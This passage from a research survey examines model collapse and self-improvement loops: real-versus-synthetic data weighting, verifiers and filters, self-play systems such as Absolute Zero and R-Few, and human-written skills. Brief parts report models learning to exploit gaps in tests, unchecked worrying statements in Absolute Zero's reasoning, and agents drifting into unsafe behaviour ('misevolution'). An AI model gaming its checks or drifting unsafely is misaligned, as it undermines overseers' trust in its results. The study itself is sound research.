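A loop that can tell its real samples from its synthetic ones doesn't have to treat them equally. He and colleagues study the refresh regime with n real and m synthetic samples per round. The next estimate gives weight w to the average of the real samples and 1 − w to the average of the synthetic ones. If k = n/m, the constant weight that minimizes the long-run error is

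w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

When the two batches are the same size, this equals 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. In the table, a model trained only on the current round's real data would have an error of 1.

| Synthetic samples per real sample | Best weight on real data | Error with best weight | Error if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

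More synthetic data lowers the best weight on real data, because a large synthetic batch reproduces the previous model almost exactly, and that model is an average over many earlier batches of real data. Small updates preserve this average. He and colleagues note that for this problem the synthetic batch is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from the previous model. Pooling real and synthetic samples gives real data even less weight than is optimal, and loses nearly half of the available benefit when synthetic samples greatly outnumber real ones.

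With a constant weight on real data, the error doesn't shrink to zero, because each round loses some of the information from older real data. With plenty of synthetic data and a weight chosen to suit the planned number of rounds T, the error can fall roughly as (log T)/T, compared with 1/T if all the real data were stored. If the model has to estimate the variance as well as the mean, the weight also has a lower limit. With 100 synthetic samples, a weight below about 1% makes the expected squared error of the variance estimate grow without limit.

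*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) also finds a golden-ratio weighting, for a regression model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly. In all the settings it analyses, real data should get at least half the weight. This is consistent with He and colleagues' smaller weights, because this paper uses equal numbers of real and synthetic answers in each round.

### Strong model collapse

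Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion: even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They analysed a linear regression with d inputs and n training examples, a share p of them synthetic. When n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

σ² · d/n + p² · c²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels and c² is the average squared difference between the correct answers and the synthetic source's answers. Only the first term shrinks as the training set grows.

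The second term, which sets a floor on the error, grows quickly with the synthetic share. With 100 inputs and both σ² and c² equal to 1, a 1% synthetic share adds an error of 0.0001, as much as noise adds with a million examples. A 10% share adds 0.01, as much as noise adds with 10,000 examples. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but the floor disappears only if that weight goes to zero as the dataset grows.

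The results of He and colleagues are compatible with those of Dohmatob and colleagues because the two analyses make opposite assumptions about the synthetic source. In the refresh regime, the source is the previous model, whose errors are random and get smaller as real data arrive. Dohmatob and colleagues' source has a fixed error that does not shrink. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks of models that train on each other's outputs. In these networks, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a model that has only stable sources.

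Real loops probably fall between the two. A language model learns from new data, but its sampling settings and training method can introduce the same bias every round. This part of the error behaves like Dohmatob and colleagues' fixed mismatch.

In their language experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple children's stories and imitations written by another GPT-2. Larger shares of imitations slowed the improvement that came with more data. The researchers expected improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment shows this less clearly than the slowdown. A language model, Mixtral, wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment measures the mismatch between two synthetic sources, not the loss of human writing. In runs that used only imitations, deeper models did better than shallower ones with less than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

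### Different meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about words. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers use conflicting definitions of model collapse. Three of the papers above illustrate the problem:

- For He and colleagues, a loop collapses if its long-run error stays above some fixed level however many samples each round uses.
- For Bakshi and Chakraborty, it collapses if its long-run error is higher than the first model's.
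- For Dohmatob and colleagues, collapse means that larger training sets stop improving the model.

With 100 samples per round and 10% real data, the counting model's long-run error is five times the first model's. This is collapse by Bakshi and Chakraborty's definition but not by He and colleagues', since larger samples would bring the error as close to zero as desired. Accumulation in the bell-curve example, with an error of 1.64, also counts as collapse under one definition but not the other.

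Papers also differ in how long they let a loop run. In *Position*, the expected number of rounds for the replace regime to reduce a finite list of outcomes to one grows in proportion to the number of samples per round. Modern training sets have billions of samples, so total collapse is too far off to be a present threat, though rare outcomes can disappear much sooner.

### The entropy-reservoir theory

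*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) proposes one explanation for why real data, teacher models, web searches and entropy bonuses all stabilize self-improvement loops. Each round draws samples from the current model, mixes in a share λ from a varied outside distribution called the entropy reservoir, and fits the next model to the result. A mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies, so if the fit is exact, the next model's entropy is at least λ times the reservoir's.

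This floor prevents total collapse but still allows a lot of narrowing. If the reservoir is spread evenly over 10,000 outcomes and λ is 10%, a model could give one answer 90% of the time, spread the other 10% over all the outcomes, and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't ensure accuracy, since random text would work very well as the reservoir. And it requires λ to stay above a minimum, though Zenil and colleagues' schedules show that this isn't always necessary.

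Chen describes outside entropy as necessary for stability too, but the theorem for loops without a reservoir is weak. It shows only that expected entropy falls to log m or below, where m is the number of samples. With a million samples, that still allows a million equally likely outcomes. The theorem's allowance for imperfect fitting also assumes that the slope of the entropy formula changes at a limited rate. For ordinary entropy, that rate grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the theorem doesn't cover rare cases.

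Chen's experiments support mixing more than they support the theory. In one, a small language model trained repeatedly on its own text. Random sampling without real data preserved some variety in word pairs, but the model became much worse at predicting real text. Replacing 10% of each batch with real text protected both variety and prediction. Preserving variety was evidently not enough, which is a reason to doubt entropy as the main target.

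In another experiment, an image generator trained for 60 rounds on its own images of handwritten digits. The digits blurred without real data but stayed recognizable with 20% real data. The generator's training losses remained low during the collapse, and only a separate, fixed classifier showed it. A third experiment gave a simple reinforcement learning agent an entropy bonus, which helped it escape a minor peak and find a higher one. The bonus contained no information about where the higher peak was, so the agent benefited from exploration, not outside data. None of the three experiments tests whether the formula predicts what share of outside data is enough.

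### When to add outside samples, and which ones

Most of these analyses draw outside data at random in every round. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the loop on its own outputs until they provide nothing new, then switches to selected outside questions. The loop is a form of self-play in mathematics, with majority votes as the answers.

They measure novelty with a separate small language model of 160 million parameters:

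1. Train the small model on the previous round's questions and answers.
2. Measure how poorly it predicts the text of the new round.
3. Subtract how poorly it predicts the text of the previous round.

If the small model fits the previous round exactly, the result equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. The loop stops when this number stays below 10% of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

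On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the number reached zero in round 3 of a basic loop. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Across six self-training methods, the number first fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Ordinary early stopping on a labelled validation set did slightly better, at 47.0%, so the rule is mainly useful where no such set exists. The warning can also come late when the task changes. After a switch from mathematics to programming, it came two rounds after the peak unless the researchers retrained the small model on the new task.

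For the outside phase, Wang and colleagues train two more small models at the stopping point, one on the generated solutions counted as correct and one on those counted as wrong. A candidate question from a public collection enters training only if it passes two tests:

- The model trained on wrong solutions predicts it better than the model trained on correct ones, which suggests that it resembles the solver's failures.
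- The text is harder to predict than the average text from the previous round, which suggests that it is new.

Using both tests raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6% to 55.7%. The first test alone beat random, difficulty-based and novelty-based selection at every budget. Adding the second helped once the budget reached 1,500 samples. Choosing questions that resembled past failures apparently worked better than choosing unfamiliar ones, since the solver may already be able to answer an unfamiliar question.

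Only the questions come from outside. The current model still writes and checks the solutions, and a solution counts as correct if it agrees with the majority, so a shared mistake can survive. The researchers removed questions that duplicated the loop's own, but that wouldn't rule out overlap with the benchmarks. The experiment compares stopping training with continuing on outside questions, so it doesn't show whether mixing in a few from the start would work better.

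Wang and colleagues justify using outside data with a theorem from information theory. Under this theorem, a model can't gain new information about the target by processing its own outputs. Zenil and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it doesn't determine how much a system can still improve, because further computation can make existing information usable. For example, Shafayat and colleagues' model roughly doubled its accuracy by training on majority votes before its accuracy declined.

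### The cost and purity of real data

The cheapest real data are often those the developer already has. In the bell-curve example, keeping every real batch made the error after 20 rounds one-fourteenth of that under the refresh regime. Developers can't always keep real data, though. Privacy laws such as California's can limit how long a company may keep personal data, and He et al. designed their method partly for such cases. Chen's comparison of reservoirs lists legal and privacy constraints for real data and high cost for human feedback. Saved copies of earlier models are free, but they add less as successive models become more alike.

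New data help less when they repeat what the model already knows. Zenil and colleagues note that a large collection of real text may therefore correct the model very little, so the grounding fraction can overstate how well grounded a training loop is.

The nominal share of outside data overstates grounding if some of the "real" text came from AI, and the effect depends on which AI. Suppose a loop uses 10% outside data and 30% of that is the loop's own earlier output, returning through the web. If that output resembles the current model's, the true outside share is 7%, and in Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula with large samples the long-run error rises from 5.3 to 7.4 times the first model's. If the 30% came from some other, unchanging model, the outside data would pull the loop just as strongly, but toward a mixture of 70% human text and 30% that model's text.

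*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screens a collection of unknown origin before training. Its score combines vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It compares these measures with a sample of text from before AI writing became common. In small English-language tests, the score ranked collections by how much AI text they contained, even when that text came from a model family the researchers had held out. The first version raised false alarms at four times the intended rate. A separate calibration sample and a more stable statistical estimate largely corrected this.

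It is unknown whether such screening improves the trained model. Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from contamination at the scale they tested, so screening had no lost accuracy to recover. Removing more text than was contaminated risked discarding useful human writing.

Detection also becomes harder as models improve. If a collection is 10% human text, and a detector wrongly rejects 10% of the human text and lets through 30% of the AI text, what remains is 25% human. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that a detector's two error rates must add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between human and AI text, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At a distance of 0.2, even the best possible detector with the same 10% rejection rate would let through 70% of the AI text, and only 12.5% of what remained would be human.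 A model that close to human writing has less error left to correct, but the loop would have little clean data to correct it with.

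## Verifiers and filters as a source of outside information

A loop can get outside information without collecting new text or measurements. A program that runs the model's code or checks its proofs also affects what the next model learns, and can do so on every attempt. With good enough checks, a loop might keep improving without new human or real-world data.

### The information argument and two replies

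The case against this possibility rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem with which Wang, Li and colleagues justified adding outside questions. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the model's training data and Z anything the model writes later. If X can influence Z only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. A model whose training data contain no clue to the height of a certain hill can write a million essays about the hill, and a successor trained on those essays still won't know the height.

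One reply is that the inequality no longer applies once a verifier adds new information. A pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one bit. If 40% of a model's answers are correct, a perfect verifier supplies 0.97 bits per answer about which are correct. A verifier that passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones supplies 0.38 bits per answer.

Zenil and colleagues make the other reply, that computation can make existing information usable. A reasoner with unlimited time could work out a fixed program's output from its code, so it would learn nothing from an interpreter, but real models have limited time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives as examples mathematicians, who reason from axioms, and AlphaZero, which learned strategy games by playing against itself. The new information must also be learnable. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable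 Information Gain* (2026) argues that a model learns little from self-play data that are too simple or so hard that they look random to it.

These replies justify different kinds of improvement. An interpreter can help a model become a better programmer, but the model needs a measurement to find the height of the hill. Zenil and colleagues also distinguish a loop without people from a loop without outside correction. A system that runs experiments and reads instruments might discover its errors with little human help.

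A model that only rereads its own work tends to change the wording. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small commercial models to improve their answers ten times in a row, in 144 sequences. Without outside checks, the average edit distance between successive answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.193 in the early steps to 0.087 in later ones. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. In other sequences, a single outside check at the third step raised the edit distance from 0.148 to 0.190. This is weak evidence that checking helps, because edit distance measures how much an answer changes rather than whether it is correct, and a model with the right answer should stop editing.

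### Sharpening

Self-training can still make a model more accurate if the model recognizes good answers more reliably than it produces them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this process sharpening. A sharpened model gives most of its probability to the answers that the original model scores highest. In the paper's main analysis, an answer's score is its log-probability under the original model.

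A model doesn't always produce its most likely answer. Suppose it begins with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses evenly among three continuations, so each answer starting with A has a probability of 20%. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, starts with A and misses the 36% answer. Finding the most likely answer can require an impractical search, but computing the probability of any given answer is easy.

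Huang and colleagues' simplest method samples many answers to each prompt, keeps the likeliest and trains the model on it. The number of samples it needs depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the original model's probability of giving its likeliest answer. If p is 1% for every prompt, the coefficient is 100, and 100 samples have a 63% chance of including the likeliest answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method of this kind needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to the coefficient. Once p exceeds 50%, greedy decoding always finds the likeliest answer, so training can stop.

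With 50 samples per prompt, training raised the accuracy of a small Phi-3.5 model by 19% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school mathematics. These are relative gains over greedy decoding with the original model. They are probably high, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

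Sharpening fails when likelihood is a poor guide to correctness. In some tests, drawing more samples lowered accuracy because the likeliest answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Yet for most prompts, at least one of 50 samples was correct, so an outside verifier could have found many correct answers that were ranked too low to be chosen by the model's own score.

### The solver-verifier gap and its predicted ceiling

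Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how far this kind of training can go. The solver's uncertainty, Uₛ, is the average negative log-probability of single answers from the model. The verifier's uncertainty, Uᵥ, is the same average for answers that the model selects from several attempts after grading them. Lower values are meant to indicate greater ability. The gap G = Uₛ − Uᵥ drives the improvement:

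dUₛ/dt = −α·E, dUᵥ/dt = −β·E, with E = k·G − b

Here t is the number of passes through the training prompts, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because α is larger than β, the solver improves faster than the verifier and the gap closes exponentially until it reaches b/k. The solver's uncertainty then settles at

Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − α/(α − β) · (G(0) − b/k)

Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 10 and the verifier's at 8, with b = 0 and α twice as large as β. The solver's uncertainty falls by 4 and the verifier's by 2, so both end at 6. Improvement stops at this predicted ceiling on ability because selecting among answers no longer helps.

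The curves fit well over ten passes, with R² above 0.9 for one Phi model. That model's accuracy on its MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. But many curves that level off look exponential over ten points, and the formula can give implausible results. If α were only 1.2 times β, the solver in the example would end at −2, which is impossible for this measure. If the solver started at a worse value, 12 instead of 10, and nothing else changed, it would finish better, at 4. Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model was very sure of its answers, even though it answered "1" to every problem.

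According to Sun and colleagues, a better verifier raises the highest performance a self-improving model can reach. They tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Accuracy for a small Llama model rose from 49.2% to 52.5% on MATH. On school mathematics, where the small model was already close to DeepSeek-V3's 91%, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.9%. Whether the outside answers were introduced early or late changed the results by at most about 2 points.

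### What a filter does to the training data

The simplest way to use a verifier is to train only on the outputs it passes. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. It keeps 36 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of the kept data is correct. Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

Now suppose the verifier shares some of the generator's errors. Half of the wrong outputs come from a shared mistake, and the verifier passes 90% of those. It still passes 20% of the other wrong outputs. It keeps 36 correct outputs, 27 with the shared mistake and 6 with other mistakes, so only 52% of the kept data is correct. The shared mistake now accounts for 82% of the errors, up from half before filtering.

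The difference grows if each new model copies its filtered training data exactly and the loop repeats. The last column shows results for a verifier that passes the shared mistake 95% of the time, slightly more often than it passes the truth.

| Rounds of filtering | No shared errors | Shared mistake passes 90% | Shared mistake passes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 52% | 51% |
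| 2 | 93% | 56% | 53% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 57% | 44% |
| Long run | 100% | 57% | 0% |

An imperfect verifier can therefore still lead to nearly perfect data if it passes every kind of wrong output less often than correct ones. When a model grades itself, its correlated judgments make the outcomes in the last two columns more likely.

Filtering synthetic data can matter more than having more of it. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though it trained on 50 times as many examples as the generator had. Filtering the examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

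### Where repeated filtering leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the right answer, which may be wrong, and passes only data points close to that estimate. Each round of filtering and retraining pulls the model toward the verifier's estimate. With enough data, the distance between the two shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

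Suppose the true value is 10, the first model's estimate is 14, the verifier's is 9, and each round moves the model's estimate 20% of the remaining distance towards the verifier's. After seven rounds the model's estimate is 10.05. Further rounds move it past 10 towards 9. A developer who saw only the first seven rounds would expect the improvement to last.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. In each round, a separate network kept the 10% of images of each digit that looked most real. The generator's final FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The retrained generator came close without training on that full set, but its verifier had trained on all 60,000 images. With verifiers trained on fewer images,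 the generator improved less or got worse. The filter also rejected too many of the harder kinds of images to generate, which limited variety.

*The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) reports that filtering reversed collapse in a language model. Adapala trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for five rounds on its own summaries of scientific papers. The filter was meant to keep summaries that scored at least 0.15 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The table gives average ROUGE-L scores on 50 held-out articles.

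| Training data | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 0.1746 | 0.1684 |
| Random selection | 0.1746 | 0.1672 |
| Filtered summaries | 0.1746 | 0.1746 |

The reported 6.6% improvement is measured from 0.1638, a low point after the first round. Compared with the original model, filtering prevented a loss but produced no gain on this measure, though two other automatic measures rose slightly. Adapala says the filter had a "small" chance of accepting a summary below the threshold, and gives that chance as 1 minus the recent average score. With scores around 0.17, the chance would be about 83%, so either the description is wrong or the filter removed very little.

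### Learning without human-written tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues replaced human-written training problems with problems from the model itself, checked by a Python interpreter. They gave the loop one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model then created and solved three kinds of problem:

- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
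- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

For the first two kinds, the model proposes a program and an input. The interpreter checks that the program runs, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output twice. That output becomes the answer key. For the third kind, the solver sees only half of the examples and must write a program that works on all of them, which discourages it from simply listing the answers.

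The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails, which favours problems that are hard but possible. For example, if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in code raised its score from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although it never trained on mathematics problems in the loop. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger Qwen code models improved more. The overall gains were 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written problems.

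The "zero" refers only to training in the loop. Every model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, so some of the gain may be sharpening. But the interpreter supplied correct answers that didn't depend on the model's predictions.

### Checking the problem and checking the answer

In a self-improvement loop, code execution can filter the problems that enter training and grade the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested these two roles separately with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote Python programs and predicted their output. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice; without the filter, any readable program could enter training.

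The solver's reward was either correctness, as checked by the interpreter, or the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always output a single whole number. They also varied how they calculated the proposer's reward, and the table shows the range of final accuracy across those variants.

| Problem filter | Solver's reward | Python (14% before training) | Tiny language (53% before training) |
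|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correctness | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displayed decimals. These problems had no stable answer, so even a reward based on the interpreter became uninformative. Such programs can't be written in the tiny language, where a solver rewarded for correctness stayed near its starting accuracy without the filter.

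A strict filter does not guarantee stability under every reward, contrary to what Pu and colleagues conclude. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, training on majority votes collapsed even though the DAPO problems had definite answers. The filter ensures that each problem has a right answer, but the model's consensus can still be wrong.

Accuracy on the Python task fell only slightly, from 67% to 65%, when the filter let through 20% of invalid programs instead of none, but it collapsed to 0.4% when the filter let through 40%. A broader average of several coding tests hid this collapse because it was still slightly above its starting level with the 40% leak.

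Feedback helps explain the sudden drop. If a fifth of proposed programs are invalid, and the verifier admits 40% of invalid programs and all valid ones, 9% of the admitted programs are invalid. If bad training data raise the invalid share of proposals to four-fifths, the same verifier admits a set that is 62% invalid.

The exact threshold is uncertain because results seem to vary between runs. A 5% leak from the start barely reduced accuracy, but introducing the same leak after 150 steps left accuracy at 48%, compared with 69% without the leak.

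Even with a strict filter, learning eventually stalled, since a verifier can reject bad problems but doesn't supply good ones. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and the model had little left to gain from old problems.

### Where verification runs out

The same verifier is much less useful on harder problems. If only 1% of outputs are correct, a verifier that passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones produces data that is 4% correct. To produce data that is 75% correct while still passing 90% of correct outputs, it could pass no more than 0.3% of wrong ones. This seriously limits a self-improving loop, because the model has the most to learn from problems it rarely solves.

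Incomplete tests are one reason wrong outputs pass. The check for stable output in *Absolute Zero* runs each program twice, so a program that prints the result of a coin toss passes half the time. Ten runs would reduce that to 1 in 512 but take five times as much compute. Hidden tests catch other mistakes, but only in behaviour that someone thought to test.

Training can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the tests. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so if it is easier to find, the model will learn it first. Lin's programming runs suggest that even an accurate test suite doesn't guarantee stable training.

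A verifier can leave some behaviour unchecked. In *Absolute Zero*, the interpreter checked only the Llama model's answers, but the model occasionally wrote worrying statements in its reasoning, which the researchers called an "uh-oh moment".

Many fields have no equivalent of a code interpreter to check a model's output. Chen and colleagues rank improvement signals by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and find that demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. They cite a study of literary translation in which repeated revision mainly improved fluency and style, with less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

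Developers can build a substitute check, but it usually depends on human work. Yi and colleagues also ran a filtering loop on news summaries, with a verifier that ranked each summary by its overlap with a reference summary from the original dataset. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off.

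## Human examples and outside supervision as anchors

When no program can check an output, people have to supply the standard. They can do this in four main ways, each of which holds a different part of the loop in place:

- A fixed set of human examples shows the system what tasks and answers should look like. It can slow a drift in subject or style, but it gives little guidance on outputs unlike any of the examples.
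- Fresh human judgments grade what the system produces now. They still work when the system starts doing something new, but the standard moves if the judges change.
- Written rules require or forbid particular behaviour. They don't cover behaviour that nobody thought of, and their effect depends on the person or program that applies them.
- Human approval of updates controls which version goes into use. It doesn't pull candidates towards anything, so the system can keep learning the wrong things between approvals.

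### How R-Few uses human examples

R-Zero, the self-play system whose proposer favours questions that the solver gets right about half the time, has none of these anchors. Its proposer and solver start as copies of one model, and a majority vote among the solver's attempts supplies each answer key. If p is the share of attempts that match the key, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2·|p − ½| − a penalty for repetition

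Before the penalty, the reward is 1 for a question with p = 50%, 0.5 for one with p = 75%, and 0 for one that the solver always answers the same way. Neither model's reward uses anything from outside the loop.

R-Few, the method introduced in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, adds a pool of human questions and answers. The pool is a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 examples from the web, so it holds roughly 2,300 or 11,600 of them. After a short warm-up that teaches the proposer the required format, one cycle works as follows:

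1. For each new question, the system draws between zero and five human examples at random and puts them in the proposer's prompt. With zero examples, the proposer works as it does in R-Zero.
2. The solver attempts each new question eight times, and the proposer earns a reward based on the solver's success rate. The proposer trains for five steps.
3. The solver attempts both the new questions and the human ones. The system keeps questions with a success rate between 30% and 70%, which means three to five successes in eight attempts.
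4. The solver trains on this mixture for ten steps. Human examples carry extra weight in its reward, so that the solver doesn't forget them.

The paper also describes an alignment reward, which would give the proposer more reward for questions closer in meaning to the human examples. It would measure closeness by the cosine similarity between the questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. But the paper's reward formula and algorithm both omit this term, so it is unclear whether the reported runs used it. If they didn't, the human examples influenced the proposer mainly through its prompt.

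The difficulty filter also weakens the anchor over time. As the solver improves, its accuracy will exceed 70% on more of the human questions, and the filter will remove these from its training. They can still appear in the proposer's prompt.

The table gives two sizes of Qwen3 model's average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner was trained on all of WebInstruct. SPICE generates its questions from documents, so it needs no human-written ones. Its scores come from its developers' report.

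| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the 5% pool, the larger model beat R-Zero by 3.0 points overall. The abstract describes this as the gain in mathematics, but the gain on the five mathematics benchmarks alone was 3.4 points.

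The 5% is a share of WebInstruct, not the grounding fraction, so human data may have made up much more than 5% of the training. If the batch size of 512 counts questions, the solver's 100 training steps used about 51,000 questions, and the 11,600 human examples could have supplied a large part of them. The comparison also lacks a model trained only on those examples, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from steering self-play and how much from ordinary training on correct answers.

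The ablations don't settle this, because none of them removes the human examples and keeps everything else. They used the larger model with the 5% pool:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Without training the proposer | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| Without the proposer's warm-up | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| Without the difficulty filter | 69.1 | 38.1 |

The text lists the loss from leaving the proposer untrained as 1.9 and 1.0 points, but those figures match the table's row for the warm-up. The table lists the losses for the untrained proposer as 3.0 and 1.5 points. Even with an untrained proposer, R-Few scored slightly above R-Zero, which averaged 67.6 and 36.3 on the same two groups of benchmarks. This suggests that human examples and the choice of questions account for at least part of R-Few's advantage.

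The evidence on drift is more direct. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 during the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more different word pairs. In R-Few, variety and length both stayed stable. Questions became harder in both systems, judged by how often the original 8-billion-parameter model got them wrong. Another company's model supplied the correct answers. The paper attributes R-Zero's increase in difficulty mainly to the length of its questions.

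The steady question length is unsurprising, because a prompt containing human questions shows the proposer how long a question should be. Steady length and vocabulary don't prove that the questions still covered varied subjects or had correct answer keys. The run was also short, and the paper describes R-Few as delaying R-Zero's plateau, not removing it.

The choice of examples also affects what the model learns. When the researchers drew human data from one subject at a time, the model usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics data helped across the widest range of subjects, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. Developers could use this to steer a loop. The result also implies that a pool of human examples would be a weaker anchor in any subject it leaves out.

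### Skills written by people and by models

In a harness loop, human examples often take the form of skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 84 tasks in 11 fields and used a program to check the result of each task. Across seven combinations of model and harness, human-written skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, from about 24% to about 41%.

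For five of the seven combinations, they also asked the model to write down the procedures it would need before attempting the task. This lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points, while human-written skills raised it by 16.5 points for the same five. The models often wrote instructions too vague to use, such as naming a software library without explaining how to call it. In specialized fields such as manufacturing and finance, the models often failed to identify the need for special knowledge.

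The human advantage ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, and human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. Before admitting a task, reviewers ran it with and without its skill to confirm that the task gave a useful signal. If they favoured tasks where the skill helped, the average gain would be higher than on an ordinary collection of tasks.

The models in that test wrote their skills in one go and got no chance to correct them. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave a newer model that chance. An agent tested a skill, studied the logs of failed attempts and revised it, with up to four candidates per skill. A separate reviewer could reject a candidate, and the agent couldn't alter the scoring. On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna as the model, the pass rates were:

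| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model in one go | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Revised by the model using scores | 60.7% |

The revised skills also beat the human-written ones with an older model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with a different harness (56.9% against 53.3%). Feedback evidently matters more than whether a person or a model writes the instructions. But people still supplied the standard, because the scores came from checking programs that human contributors had submitted with the tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the revised skills, because the agent tuned each one to a single task, whereas Li and colleagues required skills to suit a whole class of tasks.

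Human skills still outperformed the revised ones in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science and finance. Tao and colleagues looked separately at tasks that the agent never solved alone but solved at least 40% of the time with human skills. On these tasks, the human skills averaged 58.5% and the revised ones 29.2%. This selection favours the human skills, since a lucky score with them helps a task qualify, but the size of the gap suggests that some human knowledge is hard to rediscover in four attempts.

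### Drift in safety behaviour

Human examples of mathematics or office work don't preserve safe behaviour, because a self-improving system can become less safe while it trains on harmless tasks. In 2025, Shuai Shao and colleagues called such changes "misevolution". In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) credit Shao's team with the first experimental evidence that agents can develop unsafe behaviour by accumulating experience without guidance. They also note that the team's analysis concentrated on one type of loop, in which experience changes the context the model reads.

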